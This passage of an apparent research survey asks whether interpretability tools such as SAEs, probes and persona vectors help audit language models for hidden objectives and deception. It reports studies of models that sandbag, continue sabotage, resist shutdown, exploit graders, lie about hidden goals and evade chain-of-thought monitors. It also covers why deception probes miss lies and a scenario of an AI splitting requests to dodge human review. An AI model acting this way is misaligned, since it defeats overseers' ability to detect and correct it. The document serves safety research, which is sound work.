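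The unexplained 2–4% is also a problem, because in a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles, it would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. An auditor would also have to find out whether the weak activations of the other poles matter.

The LessWrong contributor testingthewaters raises a different concern, that any measure of readability depends on the text used to test it. They would like to see the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and the rare strings that make models behave strangely. A simple check would be whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

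An auditor who tests a neuron only on ordinary documents could miss part of what it does, even if her description fits every one of them. Suppose a neuron responds to legal citations and also to a secret phrase that makes the model sabotage its work. If none of the test documents contains the phrase, the auditor will label the neuron "legal citations", and every example she looks at will fit that label.

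## Does looking inside a model beat simpler methods?

Researchers can use a network's activations without fully understanding its parts. But by the standard Casper proposed in 2023, they have to use them to do something better than simpler tools can, and several groups have tested this since early 2025. White-box methods themselves differ greatly in how much data and compute they need. A linear probe takes a few thousand labelled examples and one multiplication per input, while an SAE has to learn its dictionary from a vast number of activations before anyone can use it. Some of the clearest results therefore compare one white-box method with another.

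### Spotting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported on whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in a user's request. They wanted a detector that would keep working on unfamiliar data, and they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, so it may rely on a pattern that happens to hold only in the training examples. A probe that can use only a few SAE features with clear meanings should be less likely to do this.

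The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a role. The researchers also made alarming requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 requests in the final test came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were absent from the training data.

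On these unfamiliar requests, the linear probe scored 0.999, meaning it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on similar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

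The problem is partly that SAEs discard information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the loss would have been hard to notice in a test that used only familiar requests.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data, though it had not planned to test them for this. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar flaws without SAEs, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary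 probe.

After this and similar results from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. It still suggested that developers could already use linear probes, which also read a model's activations, as monitors that need little compute. A monitor that scores 0.999 may still raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of ten million harmless requests a day, someone would have to deal with 50,000 false alarms daily. The experiment also had no black-box baseline, such as a second language model that reads and judges each request.

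### Prompts against steering vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) included that baseline. It compared methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The detection task was to identify whether a text contained the concept, and some of the texts used a related word in a different sense. The steering task was to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

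A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0, while grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. This matters because steering strongly towards a concept tends to make the model ignore the instruction.

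| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
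| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

For detection, using the difference between average activations, as in a simple steering vector, worked slightly better than asking a language model. It also takes less compute, because the model has already computed the activations. SAE features did far worse when Wu and colleagues chose them by their labels, but nearly caught up when the researchers chose them using labelled examples, so much of the gap was due to bad labels. Even then, the features barely beat a program that counted words, and choosing them this way did not improve steering.

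Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was too harsh on SAEs. They labelled features by matching them with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mostly on posts with that tag. These features steered about as well as LoRA on several of the sites, though still not as well as prompting. The comparison is not quite like for like, because Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength of each feature separately, and their simpler labels also raised the scores for prompting. They also kept only labels that occurred often, and SAEs learn common features most reliably.

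They regard steering as "controlled damage" to a model and expect prompting to remain hard to beat, since developers train models to follow prompts. Someone who wants a poem about baseball, for example, can ask for one. Steering is more useful when no instruction reliably produces the desired state. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, used it to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to treat its situation as a test. Google DeepMind notes that SAEs did not beat a plain steering vector in that case either, although researchers had hoped SAEs would provide cleaner directions.

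### Four teams and a hidden objective

In both experiments the researchers knew what they were looking for, but an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is.

Marks and colleagues (2025) turned this situation into a game at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to get high scores from the automated graders that developers use in training, even where the graders were wrong. The training included invented documents about the graders' mistakes, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and the model learned to exploit these mistakes without revealing why. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it.

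The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The successful teams had SAEs among their techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) credits the discovery to inspecting active features. But we can't tell from the game whether interpretability was necessary, because the losing team also lacked the training data, and a good text search of that data might have been enough. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would have needed one team with the data but not the weights, and another with the reverse.

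The game also takes many skilled people, who cannot play again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI investigator to play it. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the investigator can chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one case, it used those tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked the hypothesis.

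*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that, under realistic conditions, the investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. This gain came from organising the search better, with the same interpretability tools. Neither figure shows how often the investigator would have succeeded without those tools.

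### Do automated investigators benefit from internal tools?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured what each tool adds. They trained copies of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They made four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in total. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations in which an assistant showed it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Both models in each pair learned not to confess by imitating evasive answers, and one also received a penalty for confessing.

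In each trial, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 trials for each combination of target model and tool.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
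| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words a second model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The honesty vector made the investigation worse because steered models often reported misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

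Other white-box tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and only imitated evasive answers, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. They lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for models whose training had penalised confessions.

How much white-box tools help depends on the behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the investigator noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped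 the investigator find this. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

Some of the failures with the SAE were due to the investigator. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE surfaced a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might use the same evidence better, so the tools could achieve higher success rates than these. Still, the results show that a tool can give accurate hints without improving an audit.

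The black-box tools may have had an unfair advantage too. They work partly by getting a model to reproduce text like its training data, which here described or displayed the planted behaviour. A model that became deceptive by itself would have no such text to reproduce. Tests on planted flaws may also overstate how well white-box tools work, because narrow training leaves traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read.

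Later work confirms that a benchmark's results depend on how its models were made. *The Model Organism Lottery* used four white-box techniques to compare several ways of planting the same behaviour. Few patterns held across behaviours, techniques and types of model. The exception was that a training method it calls "integrated" often made models harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. All three of their white-box methods helped an investigator find a racial bias, but steering lowered the recovery rate for an age bias by 0.21. A developer who tested a tool on only one of these biases could misjudge its value.

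*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary models rather than models with planted flaws. Its system searches for surprising behaviour and explains it by editing the prompt. If a model gives odd advice, for example, the system might remove a detail about the user and see whether the advice changes. The researchers then asked AI agents to predict the outcomes of such experiments. Agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

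This is strong evidence, partly because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and another team member, Subhash Kantamneni, had helped develop NLAs. But their test concerns behaviour that depends on the prompt and that someone has already noticed, so it does not settle whether the tools could reveal something that never shows in a transcript.

### Tracing what bad training did

Tools that look inside a model have a better record of explaining how training changes it. When researchers first described emergent misalignment, nobody could tell from the training data why learning to write insecure code would make a model express a wish to harm people.

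In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair. They used an SAE to find the features whose activations changed most after this training, then steered the models with each feature separately to test its effect. In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better.

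The narrow training had apparently brought out a type of character that the model had already learned from its pretraining text, along with that character's other habits. This suggested that the change might be shallow, and a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo it. The feature could also serve as an early warning, because it was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the usual test for misalignment still gave a score of zero.

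An SAE has an advantage over a probe here because the researchers did not have to guess the explanation in advance. Even so, black-box evidence supported the same explanation. When they gave similar training to a model that reasons in writing, its chain of thought sometimes included statements that it was playing a "bad boy" persona. This clue was not available for GPT-4o, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

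Anthropic's work on persona vectors, from August 2025, starts from a trait that someone has named. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors*, give a language model a description of the trait, such as sycophancy, and it writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The contrast between the two gives a steering vector v for the model under study. Before any further training, they can then estimate what a dataset will do to the model:

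shift = average of a · v over the dataset's answers − average of a · v over the model's own answers to the same questions

If the dataset's answers average 3 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1, the shift is 2, and training on the dataset will probably make the model more sycophantic. Training on a dataset whose answers also average 1 would probably have little effect, even if some answers looked flattering to a human reader. On a large collection of real conversations, this calculation found problematic examples that a language model had missed when screening the text.

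In two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, how far the activations moved along a trait's vector during training correlated with the change in that trait at between 0.76 and 0.97. Vectors for the wrong trait correlated at between 0.34 and 0.86, so the vectors partly measure a general worsening in behaviour. Chen and colleagues also limited the change by adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, training alters the weights less in that direction. This method preserved the model's general abilities better than subtracting the vector from the finished model did.

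Persona vectors are simple tools aimed at a known target, but they still add information because they measure an effect that the text alone does not reveal. These experiments do not show how well persona vectors work on models the size of Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

### Reading the model's reasoning instead

Reading a model's chain of thought is the strongest alternative to all these tools. When a model works through a long task in writing, a second model can monitor its reasoning as it appears. The monitor needs no labelled examples and can notice problems that nobody had in mind. Google DeepMind explained why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown by reading its reasoning and editing the prompt. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that, according to OpenAI, such monitoring has also helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. In 2025, however, several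 OpenAI researchers had put their names to a paper that called it valuable but "fragile".

A year later that warning looks justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's measure of the model's control over what it writes rose to 60.9%, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

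These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign that the model conceals messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may therefore still catch a model that is not trying to hide. But OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the written reasoning.

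Anthropic has seen a related change in Claude Mythos 5.2. The model is skilled at solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read even if the model isn't hiding anything. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a forum summary, describes a test in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, took over a task after someone had begun to sabotage research. It actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its actions were much more likely to contradict its written reasoning.

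The comparison is therefore shifting in favour of white-box methods, but only because black-box methods are getting worse. In *How to train your model organism*, the more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often an investigator found it using black-box methods, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box audits should succeed less often as models reveal less in writing, but this doesn't show whether white-box methods will find what those audits miss.

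*Pando* (2026) tests this directly by training models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, following a hidden rule. For instance, a model might approve every applicant over 40 unless they had a debt. The task was designed so that nobody could work out the rule from the transcript alone. Investigators received the output of interpretability tools for the same cases and tried to predict new decisions. The results were negative. Models with a simple planted rule should be easier to interpret than a model with a complicated motive of its own, so tools that perform poorly here are unlikely to work well in a real audit.

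Black-box methods have also failed in such conditions. In an auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, these methods were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and Astra can now deliberately underperform without being noticed.

### Looking for something nobody has specified

Google DeepMind's team considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but thinks that researchers with a definite target do better to build a dataset for it. Most of this evidence fits that distinction. If researchers have labelled examples of harmful requests, they can train a linear probe that uses everything in the activations, while an SAE probe can use only the features in the SAE's dictionary. Without such examples they can't train a probe, but the SAE's list of active features at least gives them somewhere to start. The team's examples of unexpected discoveries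 include features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person or place, and signs that a model plans ahead.

A developer who wants to block requests for help with weapons should therefore begin with a probe or a second model that reads the requests. If a model becomes unpleasant after a routine update and the developer can't tell why, there is more reason to compare its SAE features before and after the update. If the developer is worried about a specific trait, such as sycophancy, a persona vector takes fewer resources and is probably more accurate.

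The evidence for the claim about discovery is weaker than the evidence for the claim about known targets. Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering on hundreds of concepts and included strong baselines. Most of the discoveries, however, are individual successes, which researchers are more likely to publish than searches that found nothing. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared discovery methods directly, the best-performing tools were black-box.

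Those tools worked by drawing out what a model had learned from text describing its own flaw. Internal tools might help more when a flaw arises unintentionally and the model never mentions it. None of these benchmarks tests that case. AuditBench and *Pando* plant the behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* starts from behaviour its system has already found by reading what models write.

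## Can a finding of no deception be trusted?

A suspicious feature found by an interpretability tool gives investigators a lead to check. But if the tool finds nothing, that result alone doesn't show whether the model is honest or the tool missed something. Developers would still like to rely on such results when a model passes every honesty test.

The hope that interpretability can rule out deception rests on the argument that a capable deceiver can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own computations. Nanda used to accept this argument. In a personal opinion essay in May 2025, he argued that people who reason this way see the flaws of black-box tests clearly but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. For AI systems far more intelligent than people, he expects neither method to be highly reliable, by which he means something like a 99.9%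 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

One of Nanda's reasons is that tools such as sparse autoencoders miss things, and researchers can misread what they find. No one has a record of what a model is really thinking, so researchers have to judge their methods by proxies of varying quality. It is also hard for researchers who find no deceptive circuit to show that they didn't overlook one, and Nanda doesn't know whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. Several explanations can fit the same network, so even an account that seems complete may not be the only one.

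A reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around the problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another reader replied that, as far as he knew, existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts they describe. Nanda thought the idea might work under a strict enough definition of understanding, but he doubted that researchers could reach that level. He also worried that a reconstruction could carry over things nobody had noticed, for instance in the exact strengths of its features.

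His argument is a forecast, and he says he is not very confident in it. Large numbers of AI systems doing research might make breakthroughs that he can't foresee. He is also more hopeful about the powerful but less extreme systems that will probably come first.

### What a clean reading is worth

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. They have a detector that catches 80% of deceptive models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of honest ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be deceptive. The detector would clear 20 of those and 855 of the 900 honest models, so a model it clears has a 20 in 875 chance of being deceptive, or about 2.3%.

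If the detector catches only 30% of deceptive models, it clears 70 of the 100, and the chance that a cleared model is deceptive is 70 in 925, or about 7.6%. The developers then learn very little from a clean reading, even though it looks the same as before.

Developers can estimate a detector's specificity by running it on answers they have good reason to think are honest. To estimate its sensitivity, they need models that they know to be deceptive in the way they fear, and nobody has a collection of those. For a finding of no deception to lower the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to 0.1%, the detector would have to catch more than 99% of deceptive models. To be 95% confident that it did, developers would have to test it on about 350 known deceptive models, and it would have to catch every one.

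### How well do deception probes work?

Researchers can at least test a detector on lies they have instructed a model to tell. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that linear probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. They had trained the probes on the activations of a model instructed either to be honest or to deceive.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and could match that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the method called for averaging the scores over each answer. When they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

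Cooney and colleagues then turned to models that had learned to lie in training, which are closer to what developers worry about. They trained 13 models to hide something, including one that acted as if the user were a woman. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine verb form, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. They scored detectors by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The median score for a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's fell from 0.85 on lies the researchers had asked for to 0.52 on these models. A probe that read the activations as the model answered "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

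Probes may do badly on unfamiliar lies because they have learned to detect something that usually accompanies lying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) identify disobedience as one candidate in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked a model for 7 + 6, told it to answer in square brackets, and supplied either "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. On questions like this, almost all the earlier probes they tested tended to rate the false answer as more truthful. The probe with the most training data, nearly 130,000 responses, ranked a true answer above a false one only about 3% of the time. Such a probe could find no deception in a model that lies because someone told it to.

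Von Klinski and colleagues built a better probe by also training it on falsehoods that a model stated because it was told to. The new probe made no ranking errors on this test or on two others they had designed, and it also did well when the model was playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The researchers still expect to find more such confusions. On one model, an earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but ranked most answers the wrong way round when the model was playing a character.

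A good overall score can also hide a poor detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims ranked deceptive cases above neutral ones about 98% of the time. But when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases, and when it was set to flag 1%, the probe caught only 18.9%. The probe read the activations of a small model replaying Gemini's transcripts, so a probe on Gemini itself might do better.

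Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results so far in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, many of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They tested the probes on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged only 3% of the honest denials. A monitor that reads only the transcripts could not distinguish the lies from the honest denials this way without knowing how each model was trained.

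On five of the eight models, the probe ranked false denials above honest ones at least 90% of the time. It scored lower on two models that hide a belief about the user's gender (81% and 83%), and lowest on one that hides its deliberate underperformance in maths (63%). A much simpler method compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial. It did about as well overall, with a median score of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%.

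The maths result is hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model may not have believed at that moment that it had the hidden goal. When they included an example of the underperformance in the conversation, the score rose to 93%. They may well be right, but an auditor whose probe finds no deception in an unfamiliar model faces the same uncertainty, without knowing how the model was trained.

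A clean reading from their eighth model could mislead an auditor. When the model's instructions say that the user is a business customer, it steers questions about AI chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these false denials, with 2% false alarms. When the instructions say that the user is on the free tier, the model behaves normally and gives the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these denials, no more than by chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free tier brings out a different persona, which does not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, the reading may be accurate for that conversation, but an auditor could not learn from it how the model treats businesses.

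The table shows how much these detection rates matter, for a denial or other answer that had a 10% chance of being false beforehand.

| Probe and setting | False answers caught | False alarms | Chance that a cleared answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 0.4% |
| The same probe, with the corrected threshold | 73% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Bird Labs model, business customer | 94% | 2% | 0.7% |
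| Bird Labs model, free user | 2% | 2% | 10% |

### Which falsehoods are deception?

All these rates depend on someone having correctly labelled the test cases as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers have the examples they need. The danger is strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal, as a poker player does when bluffing. An opossum that plays dead also misleads, but by instinct, and a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector could catch one kind and miss the other, because the two may have little in common inside the network.

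Researchers can try to distinguish deliberate deception from a learned habit by changing the situation. A dog that wants to play outside might whine at the door as though it needs the toilet. If it carries on even when its owner looks openly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door open. Similar experiments on models require care because it is often unclear what a model believes.

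Role-play can be mistaken for deception. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it wrote the scene as if for a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would count its assurance to the President as dishonest, though Gemini may have been playing a part without intending to deceive anyone.

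A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of that identity. After the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Gemini may be sincere when it claims to be Qwen, even though the claim looks like a lie to anyone who knows which model they are using.

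Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find that each helps only partly. Researchers can look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. But they still have to establish what the model believes, and they will miss deception that relies on true but misleading statements. They can also label cases by what a model writes in its chain of thought, but this counts any deception that the chain of thought doesn't reveal as honest. Or they can train a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it, but they must then check that the training worked.

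That check is circular, as Cooney and colleagues point out. Anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie another way, so the test set can contain only lies that some method can detect. They confirmed their own models' beliefs mainly by reading the chain of thought. A language model that read the same reasoning then scored 0.82, far better than any probe, partly because the researchers had selected lies that such a judge could see. A capable model might also recognise a test of a lie detector and lie more obviously than it would in real use, which would make the detector seem more sensitive than it is.

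Real incidents would avoid some of this artificiality. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Agents tried to mislead people during the incidents of 2026, which gives researchers better material, but researchers still have to work out what each agent believed and wanted. Smith and colleagues do not think the problem is insoluble. They accept that a probe trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, though at present nobody could show that it did.

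### From mechanism to intention

Better labels would not help if deception left no consistent trace in the activations. When we call a model deceptive, we describe its beliefs and aims, but interpretability tools describe parts of its computation, such as features and circuits. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that nobody knows how these two kinds of description relate, and that even much better interpretability would not be enough by itself to find out.

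Deception would be straightforward to detect if it corresponded to one part of a model's computation. Refusal, which depends on a single direction in the activations, seems to work roughly this way. But a model might represent the same fact in several overlapping ways, or build deception out of simpler abilities, such as predicting what a user will conclude.

Deception might also not correspond to any single part of a model. A chess program can identify the better of two moves by searching through possible continuations, yet no single element of the search contains that information. Angelou and Smith recall the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. An auditor who searches a model's features for the deceptive one could be making the same mistake.

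Angelou and Smith suggest studying the abilities that strategic deception probably requires, such as modeling the world, understanding what users believe, and pursuing long-term goals. Some of these may have clear internal counterparts, and researchers can study them without waiting for a model to scheme. This approach offers limited support for a finding of no deception, because a capable model is unlikely to lack these abilities, and finding them proves little when an honest assistant needs most of them too.

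Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's research agenda, goes further and argues that deception can arise from general reasoning in which no single step is deceptive. He imagines an AI system that sends experiments to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it not to think about deceiving anyone. The system notices that long instructions cause long delays, which happen because people are reviewing them, and treats the delays as a technical obstacle. It restates the problem in an abstract form that it also uses for strategy games and network routing, and finds a solution, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen small requests first. This avoids close human review, although none of the system's steps looks like a plan to deceive.

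Soares thinks the underlying problem is that deceiving the operators really would help the system reach its goal, and a good general reasoner is good at finding and using such facts. A detector sensitive enough to react to deception in abstract form might also react to ordinary strategy games. He sees two solutions. Developers could build a system that would gain nothing by deceiving them, or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless steps begin to combine in a harmful way. He also warns that a less capable system may look safely honest only because it has not yet learned to combine ideas in this way.

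Soares calls his story fanciful, and it is an argument about what could happen, not evidence that it does. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center wondered why the system would use an elaborate abstract search when a more mundane route might be available. The story is also a much bigger problem for a detector that looks for deceptive thoughts than for one that looks at results. A person or program reviewing the laboratory's records might well notice that long instructions now always arrived on the same weekday.

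### Adding a second check

Nanda concludes that developers should combine imperfect methods that fail in different cases. Suppose a probe and a monitor that reads the chain of thought each miss 10% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, the monitor misses 10% of the models the probe missed, so 1% of deceptive models escape both. If the monitor misses 60% of the models the probe missed, 6% escape both.

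Suppose each check also clears 95% of honest models, and the two checks' false alarms are unrelated. If the chance of deception starts at 10%, a clean result from the probe alone lowers it to 1.2%. A clean result from both checks lowers it to about 0.1% if their misses are unrelated, or 0.7% if they overlap as in the example. Either way, nearly 10% of honest models would set off at least one alarm, compared with 5% for the probe alone, and someone would have to investigate them.

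These figures assume that developers run both checks on every model or conversation. Nanda also suggests using cheap probes as a first layer and running more expensive tests only when a probe fires. A deceptive case would then have to trigger both to be caught. If each catches 90% of deceptive cases and their failures are unrelated, the pair would catch 81% and miss 19%. Developers can reduce the number missed by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it flags far more cases than are actually deceptive.

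Two checks are likely to fail together when they depend on the same thing. For example, a probe and a follow-up question may both fail on the Bird Labs model's free tier if the persona that answers does not believe it has a hidden goal. Two detectors tuned on the same planted lies may also miss the same lies, and researchers can measure that overlap only on lies they already know about.

Some evidence suggests that readings of a model's internals fail in different cases from other checks. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied models developed in China that repeat official falsehoods about politically sensitive subjects. A monitor with the same training would be unlikely to object to these answers, but probes on the models' activations ranked false answers above truthful ones at least 98% of the time, except on the smallest model. These lies came from the developers' ordinary training, so they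 are more realistic than ones researchers have planted.

In a separate test, agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a language model that read the transcript. The gap might have been narrower if that language model had been able to see the agent's reasoning.

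A reader of Nanda's essay gave another reason to expect internal readings to add information beyond a model's answers. Companies work much harder to make a commercial model's answers sound friendly and honest than researchers do with their test models, but they don't deliberately shape its activations in the same way. Internal evidence could therefore be more trustworthy, relative to the model's answers, than laboratory comparisons suggest. Developers could lose this advantage if they train a model against an internal signal, because that training can make the signal less informative.

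## Will theory reach real systems in time, and at what cost?

Lie detectors for AI systems lack a definition of belief, and theorists hope to supply one before those systems become dangerous. Most of their results concern ideal agents or very small networks. In one case, however, they predicted how a network's beliefs should appear in its activations, and then found them there.

### Predicting the shape of a network's beliefs

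The prediction comes from computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of predicting chaotic systems. A simple example is a hidden machine that prints digits in a repeating cycle of three steps. It prints a 0, then a 1, then either digit based on a fair coin flip. An observer who joins partway through does not know which step comes next, so she gives each a probability of one third. If she then sees a 1, it came either from the step that always prints 1 or from the coin flip, which prints 1 half the time. The first is twice as likely, so she now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the coin flip comes next and a one-third chance that the fixed 0 does.

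In general, let η be the list of her probabilities and let T⁽ˣ⁾ contain the probability of printing x and moving from each state to each other state. After seeing x, her new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

The table applies this rule to the machine.

| Digits seen so far | Belief that the next step is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the coin flip | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after that is 0 |
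|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

All three beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next digit but to different predictions for the one after. Even a network trained only to predict the next digit can therefore predict later digits better if it represents the three beliefs differently.

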